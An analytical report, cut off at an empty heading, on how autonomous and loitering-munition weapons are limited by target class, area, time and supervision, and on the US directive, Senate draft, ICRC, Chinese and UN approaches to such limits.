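# Can limited-autonomy weapons be kept within set limits?

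## What it means to limit a weapon's decisions

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Militaries have had such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow tasks and under restrictions that people set beforehand: what kinds of object the weapon may attack, where, for how long, and whether someone monitors it. It is unclear whether these restrictions hold, especially when an enemy is trying to break them.

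A loitering munition is a small drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until its sensors detect a target, then dives into it. Before an air force launches one against an enemy's air defences, a planner might program it to attack only radars whose signals match a stored list, only inside a box of 20 by 20 kilometres, and only for the next two hours. If a radar on the list starts transmitting inside the box after 70 minutes, the munition attacks it without further human approval, and the crew may find out only afterwards.

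Weapons much like this exist. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes one, the Israeli Harpy, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). In its autonomous mode, the Harpy loiters for up to nine hours, compares the emissions it receives with an onboard library of enemy radars, homes in on a match and attacks. Its manufacturer openly acknowledges that it is an autonomous weapon.

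### Who selects the target

Much of the debate starts from the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. An autonomous weapon can select targets and attack them without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

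A semi-autonomous weapon may search for potential targets, track and identify them, rank the ones an operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as a person chooses the target. The kind of software it uses does not affect whether it counts as semi-autonomous. Allen pointed out that the definitions never mention machine learning, and that extra autonomy in a hypersonic missile's flight control, for example, does not change how the missile is classified.

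One drone may fit both definitions, because an autonomous weapon is defined by what it *can* do (select and engage targets) and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is *intended* to do (engage only chosen targets). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can run a whole mission cycle by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. That operating procedure makes the Altius a semi-autonomous weapon, although the machine could be an autonomous one.

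Outside the Pentagon, people more often speak of a "loop" of decision-making. A human in the loop approves each engagement. A human on the loop watches a weapon that acts by itself and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. This is the most natural match, but not everyone uses it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, uses "on the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous, and classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as out of the loop even though crews may be able to intervene in both. That is reasonable, because a commander can switch off a sentry gun that fires at anything moving, but the switch is little use if the gun acts much faster than a person can watch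 and react. The difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much time the operator actually has to intervene.

Officials add to the confusion. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Allen had noted four years earlier that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. The 2023 text sets a looser standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

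### The decision scope

These labels leave out most of what a commander would want to know. The munition over its 20-kilometre box is an autonomous weapon, and so would be a drone free to attack anything it came across until its fuel ran out. They differ in their decision scope, the set of engagements each may carry out without asking. Five entries describe a decision scope, and each entry is a limit:

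- *Target class*: the kind of object the weapon may attack, described by features its sensors can measure, such as a radar's frequency and pulse pattern.
- *Area*: usually a geofence, a boundary on the map outside which the weapon must not attack. The weapon checks it against its own estimate of its position.
- *Time*: how long the permission to attack lasts.
- *Number of attacks*: one for a munition that destroys itself, possibly hundreds for a gun.
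- *Supervision*: whether an operator watches, and can stop the weapon.

Four familiar weapons come out very differently on this list.

| Weapon | Target class | Area | Time | Attacks | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile that finds its target after launch | Whatever its seeker can home in on | The patch the seeker covers when it switches on | Seconds to minutes | One | An operator selects the target before launch; often none afterwards |
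| Ship's close-in gun | Fast objects approaching the ship | A few kilometres around the ship | As long as the crew leaves it in automatic mode | Many, until the ammunition runs out | An operator watches and can stop it |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Emissions that match a stored library | A search area set before launch | Hours | One | None needed |
| Sea mine | Ships whose magnetism, noise or pressure wave fits its settings | The water around it | Weeks to years, unless it has a mechanism to shut itself off | One | None |

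No weapon in the table is tightly restricted in every respect. The gun may fire repeatedly, but only close to its own ship and with a sailor at the console. The mine covers a tiny area and attacks once, but it may still be armed with the same settings after the war has ended or a ferry line has reopened. The loitering munition and the missile each destroy one thing and differ mainly in flight time. The commander's picture of the area will probably still be right after a two-minute flight, but it may well be wrong after nine hours. The legal categories follow these differences only loosely. Directive 3000.09 leaves out mines, although they attack with less human involvement than anything else in the table.

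Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, call the narrow end of the range limited or "last mile" autonomy. The weapon makes the final selection within parameters that people have already set. Their examples include the Harpy, the Brimstone anti-tank missile and the LRASM, an American anti-ship missile that can pick out particular ships from a group. They put full mission autonomy at the other end, where a system receives a broad goal and plans its own attack. The decision scope of such a system seems hard to write down in five lines.

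They also count the software that takes over when a drone loses its radio link as last-mile autonomy. Ukrainian firms now sell such software as an answer to Russian jamming. (Jamming drowns out a signal the weapon needs; spoofing replaces it with a false one.) Losing the link does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security, and the drones could carry on after the signal failed. A drone that keeps chasing the aircraft its pilot chose is still semi-autonomous. If its software is allowed to pick another aircraft when the first is gone, the enemy's jamming has turned it into an autonomous weapon in mid-flight.

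### One tank formation, or any tank

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A model of tank does not qualify. A weapon that an operator sends against the ten tanks at a certain crossroads is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same weapon, with the same camera and software, is autonomous when the order is to attack tanks of that model. The camera can detect the shape of a tank but not whether the tank belongs to the group the operator had in mind.

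The clearest example is the lock-on-after-launch missile. The crew fires it before its seeker, the sensor in its nose, has detected anything. The missile flies to where the target should be, the seeker switches on, and the missile homes in on what it finds there. The directive classes it as semi-autonomous, although on a plain reading it selects its own target. This classification depends on the crew's tactics, which must make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's "acquisition basket", the space the seeker can cover when it switches on.

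A ship steaming at 30 knots covers about 9 kilometres in ten minutes, so ten minutes after the last sighting it may be anywhere in a circle of roughly 270 square kilometres. After twenty minutes the area is nearly 1,100 square kilometres, because it grows with the square of the elapsed time. To be sure of finding the ship, a missile's seeker has to search more water, which is more likely to contain other ships. The missile still formally counts as semi-autonomous, but in practice it becomes more like a weapon that attacks ships in general.

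Just Security works through a similar case on land. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade sends a drone swarm against it, but the tanks have scattered to find cover before the swarm arrives. Just Security finds the directive unclear on whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation, because it never specifies how tightly bound a group must be. The stricter reading seems better. Once the formation has dissolved, the drones can only check for "a tank of this type, in this area", which is a target class, so the enemy has moved the weapon from one category to the other by scattering.

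### The dispute over definitions

Because these distinctions are so fine, people disagree about how to classify real weapons. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted as a fully autonomous weapon, which the manufacturer disputes. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition that can reportedly select and attack targets by itself. How each drone should be classified depends not only on its capabilities but also on which functions the user had switched on and what orders the drone had been given.

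In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) try to fix the vocabulary by separating a "standard" definition, essentially the American one, from "demanding" definitions that require something closer to understanding or learning. Britain's defence ministry used a demanding definition in 2017, under which an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction". This allowed the ministry to say that it owned no fully autonomous weapons. Other demanding definitions require that a system be able to change its own rules while in use. Lundgren and Wood object that such a weapon could never pass the legal reviews required for new weapons, so adopting such a definition settles the debate over a ban in advance.

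They think the standard definition has the opposite fault. It covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines, and read literally, even a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. They propose a broad base definition with modules to add as needed, such as which functions are autonomous, whether the weapon is for use against people or objects, and whether its designers meant it to kill. This is more useful than another attempt at a single correct definition. But all ten modules they propose describe what the weapon is or does, and none covers where or for how long it may act. Those two limits matter at least as much to a commander who has to keep a weapon under control, and they could be added as modules.

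Official wording is also changing. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. By November, Lundgren and Wood could cite one from the UN group of governmental experts, which is close to the American text but covers only engagements that result in loss of life. In the United States, the White House ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days of 5 June in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). On 23 September, about three weeks after that deadline, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still treated the existing directive as the policy in force in *Winning by the Rules*.

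### Two ways for a limit to fail

Whatever the label, a limit can fail in two ways. The first is that the limit is sound but the weapon crosses it. The loitering munition might drift out of its assigned area and attack a radar across a border, keep searching after its two hours are up, or dive on a transmitter that is not a radar.

The other possibility is that the weapon keeps to every limit and still hits the wrong thing, because somebody set a limit too wide. Suppose the stored list describes a type of radar that both the enemy's air defence and a civilian airport inside the box use. The munition finds the airport's radar, matches it correctly and destroys it at a permitted place and time. The munition worked as designed, but the planner was wrong to believe that everything on the list, inside that box, for those two hours, was a legitimate target.

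Directive 3000.09 uses the term "unintended engagement" both when a weapon crosses its limits and when it stays within limits that are too wide. The term means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, and it includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Better sensors, software and locks can keep a weapon from crossing a limit, but correcting a limit that is too wide requires better knowledge of what is in the area or a narrower limit. A narrower limit can also exclude valid targets. If an airport and enemy batteries use the same radar model, removing it from the target list protects the batteries as well as the airport.

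### What the weapon measures

A weapon enforces its limits using measurements, which may not match the real situation. The munition estimates its position from satellite signals and motion sensors, then compares that estimate with the geofence. It identifies an enemy radar by checking whether a received signal resembles an entry in its library. A time limit depends on a clock, and supervision depends on a radio link and on what the operator's screen shows.

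Let *x* be the true state of affairs, *m* the weapon's measurement of it, and *L* the set of permitted states. The commander wants the weapon to attack only if *x* is in *L*, but the weapon can only test whether *m* is in *L*. When *m* and *x* agree, the two conditions are equivalent. When they disagree, the weapon may attack although *x* is outside *L*, and its records will show that it obeyed the limit. It may also hold back although *x* is inside *L*, which loses a target but harms no bystander. A limit that is too wide is a separate problem, because even when *m* and *x* agree, *L* includes states in which nobody meant the weapon to attack.

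Ordinary navigation errors are small and follow a known pattern, so a planner can allow for them with a margin. If satellite navigation is off by some metres, for example, drawing the fence a kilometre inside the line the munition must not cross is enough. But an enemy who spoofs the munition, feeding it false satellite signals, may shift its estimated position by five kilometres in any direction they choose. A one-kilometre margin is useless against that, and a larger one helps only until the enemy shifts the position further.

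A second safeguard may not help if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Designers can fit a run-time monitor, a simple and separately checked program or circuit that blocks the weapon when it is about to cross a limit. But if the monitor uses the same false position as the main computer, it will permit the same attack. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once.

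Stored data are also measurements, but older ones. A radar library records what somebody observed months or years ago, and a map of protected sites misses any changes since its last revision. NOTUS reported that early in the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The report does not attribute the strike to an autonomous weapon. But the same label would not have stopped an autonomous weapon from striking the school, and checks of the weapon's position and clock would not have detected the error.

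Some limits depend less on measurement than others. A munition with one warhead cannot attack twice, whatever its sensors register, and one without fuel comes down. When a limit relies on a measurement that fails or becomes doubtful, the result depends on the fallback action, which is what the weapon does when it cannot tell whether it is within its limits. It can abort, ask or carry on. Under the directive, it should end the engagement or get further input from an operator, but it cannot get that input if its radio link is jammed.

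### What "reliable" has to mean

The White House memorandum defines reliability much as engineers ordinarily do, as performance without failure under given conditions. It defines robustness separately, as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. For a weapon, this separation can produce a misleading reliability figure, because a maker could measure reliability on a quiet test range and count enemy interference only under robustness. Directive 3000.09 is stricter because its definition of failure expressly includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and other countermeasures.

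Following that lead, this report defines a weapon's reliability as the probability *R* that it stays within all its limits for a whole mission, under stated conditions that include what the enemy does. A figure for *R* means very little without those conditions. To use invented numbers, the same munition might have an *R* of 0.999 over an empty desert and 0.6 near a competent spoofer. The lower figure deserves more weight because the enemy can influence which one applies. Estimating *R* is the purpose of test and evaluation, the trials, simulations and analysis a military uses to judge whether a weapon behaves as required.

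Even when *R* is high, the chance of crossing a limit at least once grows with the number of missions. If *R* is 0.99 per mission, the chance of completing 100 missions without crossing a limit is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. This calculation assumes that the missions are independent. Enemy action makes them dependent, because a spoofing method that works against one munition will probably work against every munition of that type in range, so crossings happen in clusters.

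*R* also does not show whether the limits are too wide, so a weapon with an *R* of 1 may still destroy the airport's radar every time. A weapon that never fired would also have a perfect score. The directive addresses this second problem by specifying that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". *R* therefore needs to be reported with the share of legitimate targets that the weapon attacks under the same conditions.

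## The rules that require limits

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them as it does to other weapons. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions. These rules don't set how large a search area may be or how long a munition may circle over it. The most detailed public rules on area and time are in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which also supplies the standard definitions.

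### Time and area

The central clause of the Department of Defense's 2023 text requires a weapon to complete each engagement within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and within other relevant environmental and operational constraints. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. The clause covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones.

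Suppose the loitering munition with a two-hour permission picks up a listed radar after 119 minutes, and its dive takes 90 seconds. It cannot finish in time, so it must break off or get an extension. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it cannot get an extension and must break off.

The Department of Defense's 2012 text had the same clause but limited only time. A time limit restricts place only loosely, because a munition that flies at 200 kilometres an hour can be 400 kilometres away after two hours. Adding a limit on area was the most important of several changes.

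| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the engagement or *seek* operator input | End the engagement or *obtain* operator input |
| What testing, training and doctrine must achieve | They "will ensure" the required behaviour | They "will provide sufficient confidence" in it |
| The enemy to prepare for | "Adaptive adversaries" | Adaptive adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
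| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses its link | Must not select new targets by itself | No specific rule |
| Supervised defence exempt from senior review | Local defence of crewed platforms and installations | Also networked defence, and defence of uncrewed vehicles |
| Targets under that exemption | Anything except people selected as targets | Materiel (equipment) |

Under the older wording, "seek", a designer could argue that a weapon was allowed to send a request, receive no reply and proceed. The newer wording, "obtain", rules this out.

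Neither version sets a size for the area or a number of hours. Both only have to match what the commander intended, so a nine-hour search over a whole province would comply if that was the intent. The clause therefore addresses weapons that exceed their limits but does little to prevent limits that are too wide.

This matters more because of how Washington interprets "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's best-known phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must weigh the conditions in which the weapon will be used and decide to send it in, but the weapon may then act by itself. All the judgment may come before launch, so it is the limits on time and area that keep the weapon within the situation that the person judged. Just Security reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because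 the right amount of judgment depends on the environment. That is reasonable, since ships' guns and anti-radar drones need very different supervision, but the flexibility also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

### An enemy who adapts

The directive requires weapons to work as anticipated in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their methods after seeing how a weapon behaves. A munition that resists every jammer on the test range does not meet this standard if the enemy can reasonably be expected to build a different jammer.

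The wording that the department added in 2023 makes it explicit that developers must plan for countermeasures, but it also lets them leave out any that seem unrealistic or impracticable. Such a judgment can go out of date quickly. For example, spoofing satellite navigation once took specialist equipment, but hobbyists can now do it with a cheap programmable radio.

"Sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure", but probably more realistic, since no trial can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy whose actions are not yet known.

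The only clear loss from the 2012 text is its rule about lost links. It required a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, it would not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The drone from the previous section, whose software picks another aircraft when its first target is gone, would have broken this rule as soon as the enemy jammed it. The 2023 text instead exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are *intended* to act autonomously. If someone built such a mode on purpose, the result is much the same, because the drone now counts as an autonomous weapon and goes to review. The 2012 rule also covered a drone that switched targets only because it was badly designed.

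### Who has to approve

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Both reviews include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. A working group of specialists and lawyers, created in 2023, supports them. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. A substantial modification to a weapon can require a new review.

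The officials check seven points at each review, whereas the 2012 text required five at the first and six at the second. One new point addresses limits that are too wide. Before development, the reviewers must verify that the weapon's design, including the logic by which it selects what to attack, and its intended use together account for risks to non-targets. During this check, someone should point out that the munition cannot tell an airport's radar from an enemy battery's.

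The limits on time and area appear only in the first list, which has reviewers verify before development that the weapon is designed to complete engagements within them. The list for fielding covers training, testing, operator controls, protection against tampering and a legal review, but not these limits. The general requirement still applies to the finished weapon, and testers must still assess it under realistic conditions, but no senior official has to confirm specifically that the weapon, as built, stays inside its area.

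Several groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review. The largest is semi-autonomous weapons, and the others are autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers, and certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises. The defensive exemption originally covered only weapons, such as a ship's close-in gun, that locally defended a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Exempting such guns made sense because they fire near the thing they protect, at objects heading towards it, and a crew that had to approve every shot might not survive.

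In 2023 the department widened this exemption twice. Networked defence now qualifies, so the weapon no longer has to be at the installation or on the ship that it protects. An operator-supervised weapon may also defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment. For these, the text omits both the word "local" and the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. The original reasoning fits these cases less well, because an uncrewed boat may patrol busy waters far from any base and has no crew who could be killed if it doesn't fire.

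The exemption became narrower in one respect, because targets must now be materiel, meaning military equipment. This excludes weapons that select people as targets, but it does not protect people inside a target, because a crewed aircraft also counts as materiel.

Weapons exempt from the senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing, a legal review and limits on time and area. Officials must document why the exemption applies, and commanders need specific approval to use or modify the weapon in a way that falls outside the exempt category.

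### "Acceptable levels"

The directive gives no figure for how often a weapon may fail. It requires the department to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failure, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so other documents, perhaps classified ones, may contain figures. It also bases the standard of testing on the harm that an unintended engagement could cause.

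The directive does not say what failure rate is acceptable, so two officials could disagree tenfold about it and both be following the policy. There is a reasonable case against setting one figure for all weapons, since a rate tolerable in a gun that shoots at incoming missiles in mid-ocean would be reckless in a drone hunting vehicles near a town. But the directive could have set several figures, or required each programme to state its own.

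The directive excludes mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions and weapons that an operator steers by hand, as it did in 2012. Its limits on how long an engagement can last therefore don't apply to mines, the weapons that stay armed longest.

Binding law limits some mines more strictly than the directive limits any weapon. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states agreed in 1996 and the United States has ratified, sets limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must deactivate the rest, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. The protocol shows that governments can put a time limit and a failure rate into a treaty when the mechanism is simple enough to measure, though a mine's timer is far easier to specify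 than a drone's ability to recognise a tank.

### The order to rewrite the directive

One sentence in the White House memorandum NSPM-11 orders an update to the directive by 3 September 2026. The update must account for rapidly evolving AI, ensure the deliberate adoption of systems that respect the chain of command, and agree with the memorandum's general policy. That policy requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. An official could cite it to justify either shortening or strengthening the senior review. The memorandum does not mention limits on area, time or target class.

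The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the policy's first fixed revision cycle, which slightly overstates the change, because the 2012 text already had to be reissued, cancelled or certified as current within five years, or it would expire after ten. A yearly cycle is new, though, and weapons can take years to develop and test. A programme could start under one version of the rules and reach fielding three or four versions later.

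Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would mitigate the risks of a rapid update if it led to faster fielding or shorter testing. But Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

No updated directive could be found in public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the department's plans for a new command to unite its drone efforts but did not mention a revised policy. This is weak evidence that no revision exists, because the department may have finished a text without releasing it. The memorandum also orders a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of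 the rules may never be public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can check.

The command that will use these weapons is being set up. According to the memo that Vincent obtained, it should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

### The Senate's provisions

Congress could put limits into law, where a defence secretary could not remove them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee took a step towards this in its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out what the draft would require. Weapons would have to:

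- allow operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end an engagement
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give the people in control adequate monitoring data
- keep records of target selection data and logic.

The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft forbids lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS noted that the draft leaves that phrase as vague as the directive does.

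Most of the draft's language comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight. These aims conflict for any weapon designed to work without a radio link. A loitering munition flying through heavy jamming cannot report to an operator or accept manual control. The draft would rule out using the munition there if read literally, but a looser reading would require only a link that works when nobody is jamming it.

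The reported requirements mostly cover supervision and records and add no limit on area or time. Such limits would enter the law only through the review process, which already checks for them. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that weapons work against adversaries who adapt. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

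The provisions have not become law, as far as the public record shows. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reported that the committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. The House's version separately mandates updates to the policy on autonomous weapons. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a Senate vote on 14 July to end debate on taking up the bill failed, with 50 votes for and 46 against, because it needed 60. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the measure by its bill number. The Pentagon memo of 30 November plans for the case in which legislation authorising a command for autonomous systems, as the Senate draft would, "is not forthcoming".

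### The Red Cross, Britain and China

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and monitors respect for it, set out the best-known alternative in 2021. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target, duration, geographical area and scale of use, and require supervision that allows a person to intervene in time. These limits closely match the decision scope. The ICRC would also limit the situations in which the weapons are used, for example to those where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

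The limit on the situation addresses the weakness in the American clause because it makes a commander consider what else is in the area. The ICRC's suggestion to allow only targets that are military by nature, such as warships, also addresses it. An army's use of a lorry or a bridge may make it a lawful target, but a sensor can rarely detect that use. Neither suggestion fully solves the case of the shared radar. The battery's radar is military by nature and the airport's is not, but the munition measures the same signal from both, so only keeping the munition away from airports would help.

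The ICRC's proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people, whereas the US directive allows them if the three officials approve. Under the directive, a defensive weapon can skip this senior review only if it is restricted to targeting materiel. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

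The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. Every weapon is somewhat unpredictable, especially against an enemy who adapts. The ICRC gives no threshold for "sufficiently," so the word has the same problem as "acceptable" in the directive.

Britain relies on internal management. In 2024 its defence ministry published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, which covers military uses from office software to weapons. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation, and requires teams to assess risks and refer the more serious ones upwards. In its 2022 weapons policy, the ministry rejects systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide this involvement by supervising the system live or by setting its operating parameters in advance, so a geofence and a time limit can count as human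 involvement. The American position is similar, and both leave the size of the limits to whoever sets them.

China has supported a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In papers to the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it described unacceptable weapons by five features: they are lethal; they act without human intervention or control throughout the whole task; nobody can terminate them once they have started; they kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets; and they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all five to fall under the ban, so an off switch would be enough to exempt it, whatever its area of operation, duration or target class. None of the four weapons compared in the previous section comes close to having all five, and a military would have little reason to want one that did, since it could not switch the weapon off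 or direct it at the enemy. The 2022 paper classes as "acceptable" any weapon that stays under human control and that people can suspend at any time.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the protocol on mines. In 2016 the states created a group of governmental experts, which has led the work since. In 2023 the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding instrument by 2026. As of July 2026, Just Security judged that the core goals remained out of reach, partly because states could not agree on a definition.

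Governments have found it easier to agree on limits. The group's 2023 report, which every participating government accepted, recommends that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The text the group has been negotiating since then keeps this approach. It would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the others, with limits on targets, time, area and scale as ways to achieve it.

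This wording is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it names target types and scale as well as time and area. It is also weaker, because "should" and "when necessary" leave the decision to each government, and it sets no maximum area, duration or failure rate. It does not ban weapons that target people as such, a ban the ICRC regards as essential. Because the group's definition covers only lethal engagements, it might not cover a drone that destroys empty radar stations.

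The group's mandate required it to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026, which had to choose between negotiating a new protocol, holding more talks, or doing neither. Any protocol would take years to negotiate and enter into force, and would bind only the states that ratified it. The convention works by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a protocol. Supporters of a treaty have therefore also used the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations, but its resolutions are not binding.

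### Treaty or national policy

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, acknowledged that the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Events since then have strengthened one part of its case. A deputy secretary signed the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive, and a one-sentence order was enough to reopen the policy in 2026. In February 2026 the Pentagon also rejected the terms of the AI company Anthropic, which would not let the department use its products for fully autonomous weapons. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch took this as a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That conclusion seems premature, because a government can refuse to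 let a supplier set its policy and still keep strict rules of its own. But the dispute did show that the safeguards depend on the administration in office.

Those who prefer national policy to a treaty cite how fast the technology changes. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on military AI may be outdated six months after it is written. A treaty takes longer to write and far longer to amend. American governments have also argued for years that the existing law of war is sufficient, and that new rules should wait until states understand the weapons better. The directive gives some support to the case for national policy, because a single revision added a limit on area to the existing limit on time and addressed several other gaps, without needing other countries' consent.

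The objection that technology changes faster than rules applies mainly to rules about specific technologies, such as neural networks. A rule that a weapon must stop attacking when its time limit expires, or when it can no longer determine its position, would stay relevant because it does not depend on how the weapon works. The mine protocol has regulated timers for thirty years without specifying their electronics.

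A more serious difficulty is that a treaty reached by consensus, unlike national rules, can be no stricter than the least willing government will accept. If China's five features became the agreed definition, the ban would affect no weapon in any arsenal, yet states could cite it as proof that the problem was solved. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a drone's software had a geofence switched on, so a state that joined in good faith might doubt that its rivals were complying.

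But a national policy does not bind the opponent. If a munition aborts its attack when jammed, the enemy has an incentive to jam it, and a military that follows this rule unilaterally may fail to hit targets that a less careful opponent would hit. Under that pressure, commanders will want to have the munition continue its attack when jammed. A treaty that held both sides to the same rule would reduce the pressure, provided each side believed the other was complying. A domestic law of the kind Horowitz favours, requiring human decisions on the use of force, would make the rule harder to abandon but would still not bind the opponent.

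## Human supervision as a limit

Many of the rules described so far, including the Senate's draft and the Pentagon's exemption for supervised defensive weapons, rely on an operator who watches the weapon and can stop it.

A geofence or a target list rules out certain attacks beforehand. An operator is meant to stop the attacks nobody thought to rule out, such as one on an airliner flying towards a warship at a height and speed that the ship's defences are set to engage.

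### What the argument assumes

The argument for relying on an operator has four premises:

1. The operator sees what the weapon is about to do.
2. The operator understands the situation well enough to recognise a wrong target.
3. There is enough time to stop the weapon.
4. The order to stop reaches the weapon.

An operator who is willing to overrule the machine will prevent unintended engagements if all four conditions hold at the same moment. If each holds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four hold together only about 66 percent of the time, and about a third of unintended engagements go ahead. In battle the conditions are unlikely to be independent, because an attack by many missiles at once both clutters the screen and uses up the time available.

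What a weapon does when its operator does nothing also matters. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, uses a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, it gives the operator a limited time to object and then goes ahead. Human-on-the-loop weapons are at step six, so they keep firing if the operator is too distracted or overloaded to object, whereas a weapon at step five would not attack without approval.

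### The time budget

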